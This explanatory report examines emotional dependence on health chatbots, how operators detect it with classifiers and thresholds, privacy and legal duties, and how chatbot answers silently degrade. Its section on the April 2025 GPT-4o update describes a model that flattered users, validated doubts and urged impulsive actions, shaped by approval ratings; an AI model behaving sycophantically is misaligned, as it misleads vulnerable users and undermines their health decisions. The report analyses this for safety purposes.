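*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. Sixty carried on using the internet and AI as usual, which gave the study the kind of comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The other 89 agreed to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters. The suggested topics included physical and psychological symptoms, so the study is somewhat closer to health use.

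Attachment scores rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. This difference of 33 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 64. Attachment was also one of 20 measures in the main comparison, and a result this strong could fairly easily arise by chance among that many. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot.

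Measured dependence, by contrast, rose by about 9% in both groups. Thirteen of the 89 active users and nine of the 60 others, about 15% of each group, reported at least one of five symptoms, such as loss of control or withdrawal. Withdrawal scores rose by 18% among active users and by 16% in the comparison group, who had carried on as before. Without that comparison, the rise among active users would have looked worrying.

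Attachment and dependence therefore need separate measures. A patient may grow fond of a chatbot and still stop using it easily. But the study was too small to rule out a modest rise in dependence, and five weeks may be too short for one to appear.

Active users were somewhat more likely than the others to say that they relied on AI for decisions about important matters, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were clearly more likely to call AI a primary source of mental-health support, though on average they still disagreed that it was one. The researchers had asked them to use it for emotional matters every day, so some increase was to be expected. The two groups hardly differed on whether AI had reduced their time with friends and family.

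*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people appeared to account for the link. The researchers tried to correct statistically for the 63% who did not return. However, they did not assign anyone to use the service, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to it for company.

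### Help and harm in the same person

Surveys can show how many people report a symptom but not much about how it developed. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments or planning, and had drifted into personal matters without deciding to. One participant realised what had happened only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much.

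A man in the study had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost. He said the chatbot helped him examine his thoughts and made him feel less lonely. He later built a romantic persona in it and used it for hours at a time, and when he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". His case is hard to classify as either help or harm. The chatbot had not displaced his therapy, since he had already stopped going. Vecchione and colleagues argue that what looks like over-reliance may reflect a lack of other care, in which case restricting the chatbot could leave such a person without any support.

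Of these studies, the interviews also come closest to providing evidence on reassurance. Some participants kept seeking reassurance even though they knew the chatbot tended to agree with them. One said that its continual questions made her "spiral worse" and that a conversation with a human therapist then settled the matter. Another thought the chatbot had encouraged her to dissect situations she would otherwise have got over sooner. They were worrying mostly about relationships and daily life, so their accounts only suggest what might happen with health worries such as a lump or a racing heart. The researchers also sought out people who used chatbots for support, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

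Some studies have also found benefits. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and eased distress, and others in which users put the chatbot ahead of real relationships. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2017 trial in which young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety used the scripted chatbot Woebot for two weeks, and their depression eased. These participants were closer to a patient population than those in the other studies here, but a scripted program from 2017 is a poor guide to how people respond to today's chatbots. Vecchione and colleagues report that company employees with a financial stake conducted several of the early studies that found benefits.

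The benefits and harms are hard to compare because researchers usually measured them in different people over different periods. Relief from distress can appear within days, while a decline in social contact may take a year to show. A health chatbot could therefore do well in a two-week trial and still cause problems for some long-term users.

### Frequent use in someone with a chronic illness

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, dependence was most clearly associated with heavier use. But frequent use would be a poor warning sign for people with chronic illnesses, who often have good reasons to ask a lot of questions.

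Suppose two people each send a health chatbot 40 messages a week. One has type 1 diabetes and asks about a new recipe, a long run, a stomach bug and a change of time zone. She uses the answers and attends her clinic. The other asks about the same harmless palpitation 35 times, feels calm for an hour after each reply and has stopped seeing friends in case it happens while he is out. A limit of 30 messages a week would flag both but miss a third person who writes only twice a week and has cancelled his cardiology appointments because the chatbot told him he sounded fine.

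To tell these people apart, the operator would need to know whether the questions are new, whether the answers settle them, and what the person has given up. Even then, illness can produce the same pattern as in the trial. When someone's arthritis flares up, she may ask more questions, go out less and feel lonelier in the same week. Her data would link heavy use with poor well-being even if the chatbot helped her more than anything else that week.

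Questionnaires can also mislead. The trial's dependence scale covers a sense of needing the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. A man with kidney failure who uses a chatbot to check the potassium in every meal could truthfully report both. His score would partly reflect his need to monitor his diet, so researchers should test such scales in people with chronic illnesses before comparing them with healthy adults.

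Other findings may not apply to health chatbots either. The MIT and OpenAI trial, the platform analysis, the five-week study and the interviews all concerned general-purpose chatbots, and the Character.AI study concerned companions. None of these recruited people as patients being treated for a particular illness. Attachment may be weaker when a chatbot mostly explains blood tests and has no persona, but reassurance-seeking may be stronger because people ask it about their symptoms. In the five-week study, active users became more comfortable discussing their health with AI than the comparison group did. This could help people who are too embarrassed to mention a symptom to a doctor, or make them less likely to mention it to one.

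### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Attachment becomes a practical problem when an operator updates or closes a chatbot. The man with the romantic persona said the persona had been "lobotomized" when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind it. He tried to rebuild it on another service but felt the new version was only a copy. A participant in the five-week study cried when she said goodbye to ChatGPT at the end. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, power users reported slightly more distress than other users at changes to the chatbot's voice or personality. These accounts show that some people grieve, but not how many do or for how long.

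Kelly and colleagues use the term "artificial intelligence discontinuation effects" (AI-DICE) for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when a mental-health chatbot suddenly ends or gets worse. They distinguish grief over a lost relationship from dependency, meaning reliance on the chatbot to cope, and from addiction-like use, in which a person is preoccupied and cannot cut down. They treat all of these as hypothesised risks, and "generative AI addiction" is not a formal diagnosis.

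Kelly and colleagues compare the ending of a chatbot service with the end of psychotherapy, where a therapist normally plans the ending with the client, reviews progress and arranges further support. Chatbot services often end because a grant runs out or a company changes its plans. The researchers classify these endings by whether the operator planned them and whether users knew in advance.

| | Users know in advance | Users do not know |
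|---|---|---|
| Planned | The service has an end date and gradually reduces its support | An update changes how the chatbot responds, without warning |
| Unplanned | A security incident forces a shutdown after brief notice | The company becomes insolvent and its servers stop |

An unannounced update is easy to overlook because the chatbot still works. The operator may see it as a routine safety improvement, while the user may feel that someone she knew is gone.

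For planned endings, Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering, which they call "scaffold then fade". A hypothetical chatbot that helps people manage anxiety might announce three months ahead that it will close. In the first month it continues daily check-ins. In the second it asks the user to suggest a way of coping before offering one, and in the third it checks in once a week. At the end she can download a summary of what helped, a relapse plan and a list of local services. People at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, would get a longer taper and an earlier referral to a human. If there is no time to taper, the chatbot should at least explain why it is ending, acknowledge that the user may be upset and tell her where else to get help.

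Kelly and colleagues say that their model "remains to be validated". They suggest that planning for the end from the outset might make treatment more effective, but describe this as "not yet empirically established". Warning people at the start could weaken the bond that helps the treatment work, although Kelly and colleagues point out that fewer people drop out of psychotherapy when it has a fixed length. No questionnaire exists specifically to measure the effects of an ending, so researchers would have to adapt existing ones. They would also need to distinguish grief from a return of the original illness. If a user's depression worsens after a shutdown, she may miss the chatbot, she may have lost support that was still working, or the benefit may have been wearing off anyway.

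Tapering also assumes that the user should eventually manage alone, which is a reasonable aim for someone learning to handle panic attacks but less so for someone with lifelong diabetes. Kelly and colleagues themselves think that continued access may be better than even the best-planned ending, but an operator that rents its model may be unable to promise continued access.

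## How operators detect dependence and when they step in with a user

Operators need to look at what people write and how their use changes, because a cap on weekly messages would flag the woman with diabetes but miss the man who cancelled his cardiology appointments. They can use a classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories, and then have a person check the cases it picks out.

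### Defining and labelling dependence

The operator first writes down what it is looking for. OpenAI does this in "taxonomies", detailed guides to a type of sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and doesn't want. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a taxonomy for emotional reliance that separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines emotional dependence in more clinical terms, including craving, submission and self-deception. Someone who cancels dinners to talk to ChatGPT might meet OpenAI's definition but not the report's.

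Neither definition fits health use very well. The man who asks 35 times a week about the same palpitation may feel no attachment to the chatbot, so a health operator would need to add reassurance-seeking and missed care to either definition. Existing measures may also differ from how users see their own behaviour. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing dependence scales, and their own accounts matched time-based measures particularly poorly.

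Next, people read real conversations and label them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined 14 behaviours, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified, or saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. They looked for these behaviours in 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. Three to five annotators read each conversation, and a label was kept only if most of them agreed. The annotators came from computer science and communication, but a health operator would want clinicians.

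The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The median for the 14 behaviours was 0.73. The lowest value was 0.53, for compulsive return, a behaviour close to what a health operator would most want to detect.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but only 12 conversations (10.5%) contained visible harm linked to the chatbot. An operator that treated any of these behaviours as dependence would flag most of these companion users. Nguyen and colleagues think recurring and compounding patterns are a better warning sign, because they often occurred alongside harm. Some of that overlap comes from the definitions, since the list of harms included dependency and attachment.

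### Building the classifier

The operator can then train a classifier on the labels, or give a general-purpose language model the definition and a few examples. Nguyen and colleagues used the second method with three open models on their own computers, so the donated conversations never went to an outside company. Along with each message, the models received up to five turns before it and up to five after it.

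At least one version of the classifier met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. No version found any instance of the other two, which are the behaviours closest to dependence. These were compulsive return, which occurred once in the data, and saying there was no need to talk to others, which occurred five times. The data may partly explain the failure. Among the 63 people whose chat histories had usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day, which is too short to show anyone coming back compulsively.

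A classifier that does well in such a test can still do badly on live traffic. The researchers tested each classifier on a mix of one positive example to four negatives, and warn that the results don't indicate its precision at natural rates. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, for example, occurred only 16 times in 12,726 user messages. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of such claims and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages. In the test mix, 90% of its flags would be right. In the full set of messages, it would produce about 14 correct flags and 318 false ones, so only 4% would be right.

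### What OpenAI's figures measure

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users might be unusually attached to ChatGPT and that 0.03% of messages showed signs of such attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of such users at 1.2 million, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two 0.15% figures are separate measurements, although some people may count in both.

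The gap between 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages suggests that a reviewer who read one of these users' messages at random would probably see nothing unusual. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment, and the proportion would be lower if they sent more. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, because it could include the same people every week or different ones.

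OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its numbers considerably. It has not reported its detection system's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) or specificity (the share of other people it correctly does not flag).

The company's psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from old and new models, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They were judging ChatGPT's behaviour, so these figures don't show how well clinicians would agree on which users are dependent. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If two clinicians each approved half of the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and a score of 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

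On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance 50% of the time, and the October version 97%. These figures, too, measure the model's replies, so they could improve even while the number of dependent users went up.

The size of the improvement should also be interpreted cautiously. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model graded the replies, and the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The old model therefore scored low by design, and almost any different model would probably have scored higher. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from the older GPT-4o in 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. That is a real improvement, but the clinicians' result and the automated score use different older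 models for comparison, so they can't directly confirm each other.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within a year on whether the harms had become less common. The company's later safety documents mostly extend the tests of replies:

- In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the safety tests it runs before release.
- In July 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 0.91 for its GPT-Live-1 voice model on artificial, deliberately difficult prompts about emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode.
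- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests, and better on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18, who get stricter rules.

None of these scores updates the 0.15%, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was still citing that figure in February.

Anthropic has published figures on a related problem with its chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but the problem was concentrated in personal subjects, including health and wellness. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. These figures don't measure dependence, and they count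 conversations, whereas OpenAI's count people. Operators may not be able to rely on complaints to find such cases, because in feedback data users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a health chatbot has 100,000 users and 0.15% of them are dependent, the share OpenAI gave for possible attachment. The operator's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both invented for the example.

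| | 0.15% are dependent | 5% are dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 150 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 135 | 4,500 |
| Missed | 15 | 500 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 999 | 950 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 83% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but in the first, non-dependent people outnumber dependent ones by so much that a 1% error rate among them produces seven false flags for every true one. OpenAI compares its own problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

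ChatGPT's actual error rates are probably different. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of users would flag more than 1% in total, so the 0.15% must come from a system with a lower false-positive rate, unless OpenAI corrected its estimate for errors. Even so, if 0.15% is the share of users flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about two-thirds of those flags wrong.

An operator can improve these odds by raising the specificity. At 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity, the example would have about 100 false flags and a positive predictive value of 57%. In practice, a stricter classifier usually also misses more dependent users. The operator could also check only a group in which dependence is more common, such as people who have asked about the same symptom every day for two weeks. The 5% column shows how much this could help, but everyone outside the group would go unchecked.

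Human reviewers can filter the flags further. If they confirm 85% of the true cases that reach them and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones, they would pass on about 115 true cases and 100 false ones, so 53% of the cases they pass on would be true. At ten minutes each, the 1,134 flags would take 189 hours to review. Reviewers who see mostly false flags may also start to dismiss cases by habit, so the share of true cases they confirm might fall below the assumed 85%.

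### Judging weeks of conversation

The classifier described so far looks at a message and a few turns around it. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that this is too short a stretch of conversation for judging mental-health safety. Most of them are psychiatrists or researchers in the field, and they start from cases they and their colleagues see: a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without the chatbot ever writing anything overtly unsafe. They compare checking only the final reply to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice.

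Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges, and OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in conversations that long. Tests of chatbots are usually much shorter. Many cover one reply, newer ones often cover five turns, and the longest that Morrin and colleagues describe, from OpenAI, covers 40. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to record when a warning sign first appears, whether the chatbot challenges or confirms it, and how quickly the signs build up.

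They name four processes that can do harm even when every reply looks acceptable. Some of these are much easier to detect from the chatbot's log than others.

| Signal | What a log can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Returns within minutes, the same question many times a day, mentions of trying to stop | Use of other chatbots |
| Lost sleep | Messages at 3 a.m. on many nights | Night shifts, a new baby, or pain that would have kept the person awake anyway |
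| Withdrawal from people | A cancelled visit, if the user mentions it | Every cancelled visit that the user doesn't mention |
| Narrowing attention | A growing share of messages about one symptom or about the chatbot itself | Interests the person pursues elsewhere |

Compulsive use is the easiest of these signs to detect because timestamps record it regardless of what the person writes. Withdrawal from other people is the hardest to detect, even though it is a large part of dependence. An operator could occasionally ask users, "Have you put off seeing anyone this week?", since their answers would be more useful than a guess from the transcript.

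The operator needs a rule for combining daily scores into a trajectory. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags an ordinary user on 2% of days. If one flag is enough to open a case, about 25% of ordinary users will have a case within 14 days. If the rule requires flags on three separate days, only about 0.25% will. A dependent user whose signs are visible on 30% of days would still have an 84% chance of meeting the stricter rule in that period.

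That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but for people with chronic illnesses they won't be. The man with kidney failure who checks the potassium in every meal may trigger the same false flag every day, so he would easily meet a three-day rule. It might help to require two kinds of signal, such as repeated questions and a missed appointment. The operator could also compare each person's use with their own earlier use, which would at least detect a change.

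Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts have limits, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to ask people how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view and how they slept. They also want researchers to link donated conversations to health records, with consent. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test whether a trajectory score predicts harm better than a score for single messages. Weeks of context probably add something, but nobody can yet say how much. Morrin and colleagues accept that single messages still matter in emergencies, and an operator shouldn't wait for a pattern when someone writes that she has just taken an overdose.

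OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect later conversations. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI does not describe using them for dependence, where the signs are even more likely to be spread over many conversations.

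### What an operator can do

Once a user's case passes the threshold, the operator's mildest option is a reminder to take a break. ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Reminders require almost no resources, but as Platformer points out, people can easily ignore them. A reminder that appears after a long session would also miss the man with the palpitation, who asks brief questions all day. A health chatbot should never interrupt someone who is working out what to do about a double dose of insulin.

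The next option is to change the chatbot's replies. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too attached. In the company's sample reply to a user who prefers ChatGPT to people, the chatbot says it wants to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it easier. Platformer's writer doubted that this question was a good way to reduce dependence, because it invites the user to keep talking and praise the chatbot.

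If a user keeps asking about his palpitations for reassurance, the operator could have the chatbot answer the question once. When he asks again the next day, it could point out that he has already asked, check whether anything has changed, and remind him what his doctor told him to watch for. It would have to keep asking about new symptoms, because anxious people also have heart attacks.

A change in a chatbot's tone can hurt users who are attached to it. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who treated her chatbot as a romantic partner, was disappointed that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. Morrin and colleagues are also wary of abrupt refusals. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt help that was working. They don't claim that this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful,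 but it is a good reason for operators to test how a refusal affects people before treating it as the safe choice.

The third option is to offer contact with a person. In an interview with Platformer, Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, suggested a button that would connect users directly to help without switching to the phone app. The help also has to be accessible. Another participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study became more distressed when her chatbot recommended therapy, because she couldn't afford it. A hospital that runs its own chatbot could offer something more useful, such as a call from a nurse or a new date for the appointment the patient cancelled.

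The last option is a crisis hand-over, which is for danger to life. Being dependent on a chatbot is not in itself a reason for one. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, shows how a hand-over can work:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
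3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no part of the conversation.

The feature helps only people who signed up beforehand, and an hour is a long time in an emergency, so ChatGPT also shows helpline numbers in the chat. In September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of privacy concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

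### Setting a threshold for each step

An intervention threshold is a value fixed in advance at which the operator must act. This section covers thresholds for individual users, since thresholds for the whole system raise different questions. A break reminder and a message to a user's relative need different thresholds because their consequences differ greatly.

Let *p* be the probability that the user really needs the step, *M* the harm of withholding it from someone who does, and *F* the harm of imposing it on someone who doesn't. Acting is better on average when

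*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a case of dependence is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should step in once the probability of dependence exceeds 1 in 10. The ratios below are invented, and an operator would have to agree on its own ratios with clinicians and patients.

| Step | Needed if the user is | Missed case compared with false alarm | Act above |
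|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Dependent | 19 times as bad | 5% |
| Changed replies | Dependent | 9 times as bad | 10% |
| Offer of a nurse's call | Dependent | 4 times as bad | 20% |
| Helpline number in the chat | Suicidal | 99 times as bad | 1% |
| Message to a trusted contact | Suicidal | 2 times as bad | 33% |

In the earlier example, a flagged user had a 12% chance of being dependent. That is high enough to justify a reminder or a change in the chatbot's replies, but too low to justify the nurse's call. After human review, the chance was 53%, which was high enough for the call. The operator can therefore automate the mild steps and have reviewers check flagged users before it takes the costly ones.

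Both crisis steps are meant to prevent a death, but they have very different thresholds because mistakes do different amounts of harm. A user who is shown a helpline number by mistake loses a few seconds, but if his sister is mistakenly told that he may be suicidal, he could lose her trust and might never mention such thoughts to a chatbot again.

*M* also depends on whether the step works. If everyone ignores break reminders, withholding one does no harm, and no threshold makes the reminder worth sending. The harm from false alarms can also grow with repetition. Morrin and colleagues warn that frequent or intrusive interruptions may drive users away, possibly to a chatbot with no safeguards. The ratios start as guesses, so operators should record what happens after each step and revise them.

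### The privacy objection

To detect dependence, an operator has to track for weeks what users write about their bodies and fears, and then store a judgement about them. Someone who came to ask about a rash didn't agree to that. A label such as "possibly dependent" could leak, or an insurer or a court might demand it. In the example above, the label would also be wrong for most of the people who had it. If users suspect the chatbot is assessing them, they may stop mentioning the symptoms and thoughts that matter most.

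Defenders of monitoring can answer that the chatbot has to process each message anyway to reply, and that a program can score the message without a person reading it. An operator can also limit what it keeps and shares. OpenAI's safety summaries expire, and a trusted contact never sees the conversation. For research that links conversations to health records, Morrin and colleagues recommend consent, minimal use of data, anonymisation, separate storage of identities and strict access controls.

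This answer is convincing for emergencies, where the danger is grave and the operator needs little history. It is weaker for dependence, which is rarely urgent and which operators can't detect without a history. Privacy protections also limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. A reasonable compromise would be to ask people whether they want their use tracked, delete the scores after a few weeks, and show the results to the user before anyone else. A message such as "You have asked about this palpitation on 12 of the last 14 days" might help the user more than a silent flag, and it draws only on what the user has already told the chatbot.

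### What the law requires

Legislators have so far written clearer duties for crises than for dependence. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated interactions. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

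From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret on its own, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when a classifier wrongly flags more users who are not.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, likewise requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind both adults and minors that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours of continuing use. Neither state requires operators to measure whether adults are becoming dependent. It is also unclear which health chatbots the two laws cover. A chatbot that checks in every evening and remembers a patient's worries could count as a companion, while one that only explains blood tests probably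 wouldn't.

China has gone further, with rules on human-like AI interaction services that took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human takeover of the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. The final rules may differ, so operators in China need to check these duties against the version in force. Operators required to assess dependence would also face the base-rate problem, since most of the users they flagged might not be dependent.

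## How a chatbot's answers get worse without anyone noticing

People who depend on a chatbot have often stopped checking its answers, so they are unlikely to notice when the answers get worse. This may happen without any malfunction, because users ask new questions, medical guidance changes, the model is updated, someone edits its instructions, or the chatbot draws on its own notes about the user.

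### New questions and old knowledge

A health chatbot's answers can get worse overall because different people start using it. Suppose a hospital launches a chatbot for people recovering from knee surgery. It gets 2% of general recovery questions wrong and 15% of questions about drug interactions. At launch, one question in ten is about interactions, so 3.3% of all answers are wrong. A year later, older patients with longer medication lists have started using it, and four questions in ten are about interactions. Now 7.2% of answers are wrong, although the chatbot would answer each question as it did before. Rerunning the launch test would give the same result as at launch, because the test questions haven't changed.

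Medical guidance can also change while the chatbot stays the same. A language model learns from text written before a certain date and tends to repeat what most of that text says. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues advice on screening, lowered its recommended age for women to start regular mammograms from 50 to 40. A model trained on years of older articles might still tell a woman of 43 that routine screening starts at 50. The chatbot may find the new age if it searches the web, but if nobody has updated the answer key for the operator's own test, the old answer will still be scored as correct and the new one as wrong.

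### When the supplier changes the model

An operator that rents its model may get a new version that is better on average but worse on the questions where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 900 general questions from 90% to 94% and lowers it on 100 medication questions from 90% to 75%. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.1%, so the operator would probably welcome the update, even though the number of wrong answers about medication rose from 10 to 25.

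A model's test scores can change a lot from one release to the next. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive releases from each of four families of downloadable models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Every model took the same five tests of truthfulness, social bias and handling of harmful content, with 200 questions per test and three ways of presenting them. Between releases, scores rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 points in a simulation where only chance varied.

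Almost half of the score changes (47.5%) were decreases. The truthfulness score dropped from 51.3% for Qwen2 to 24.7% for Qwen2.5. Gemma's third release scored higher than its predecessor on one bias test (65.0% versus 30.3%) but lower on truthfulness (29.7% versus 35.2%).

Fan and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. They used one fixed sample of 200 questions per test and did not check how different questions would have changed the scores. By a standard calculation, a score of 60% on 200 questions is uncertain by about seven points either way, so a fall of three or four points on one test may be noise. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and none was designed for health. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 235 billion in the model that Saint-Luc runs. The audit does support the modest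 rule that an operator shouldn't carry a score over to a new release without repeating the test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in how people judge answers instead of giving better ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It might have agreed with the woman on sertraline that she no longer needed her tablets.

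The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for some answers over others during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so adding them probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong. It didn't announce the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

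In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It explained, in a passage quoted by software developer Willison (2025) on his blog, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Relying on short-term feedback is an especially serious weakness in health, where a patient can give advice a thumbs-up weeks before she finds out whether it was any good.

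By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. That was quick, but the change was conspicuous and ChatGPT has an enormous number of users. The problem might have taken much longer to become clear to an operator with a few thousand patients, or if the new version had agreed with people only slightly too often. In its account, OpenAI does not say how many health answers changed or whether any of them harmed someone.

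### Edited instructions and vanishing disclaimers

Before it restored the old model, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. An edit can also do damage just as quickly. If an operator adds "answer in under 80 words" because users complained about length, the chatbot might drop the sentence about tapering an antidepressant. If a stricter safety filter blocks every message containing "overdose", a parent who has accidentally given a child two doses of paracetamol gets a refusal instead of the number for a poison centre.

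Warnings can also disappear without an announcement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

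The researchers also asked models to interpret medical images and found that disclaimers disappeared even across versions with the same name. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that year might not have known that anything had changed.

The 2022 figure comes from only one model. The researchers tested all the models in early 2025, so they compared generations of models and did not follow one service over time. Their 2025 average for images, 1.05%, looks wrong, because Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. That would put an equal-weighted average of the four 2025 models near 10%.

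The share of answers with a disclaimer also varied widely by subject. The 2022 model included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. If users had switched from asking about mental health to asking about medication safety, nearly all of the disclaimers would have disappeared without anyone changing the chatbot.

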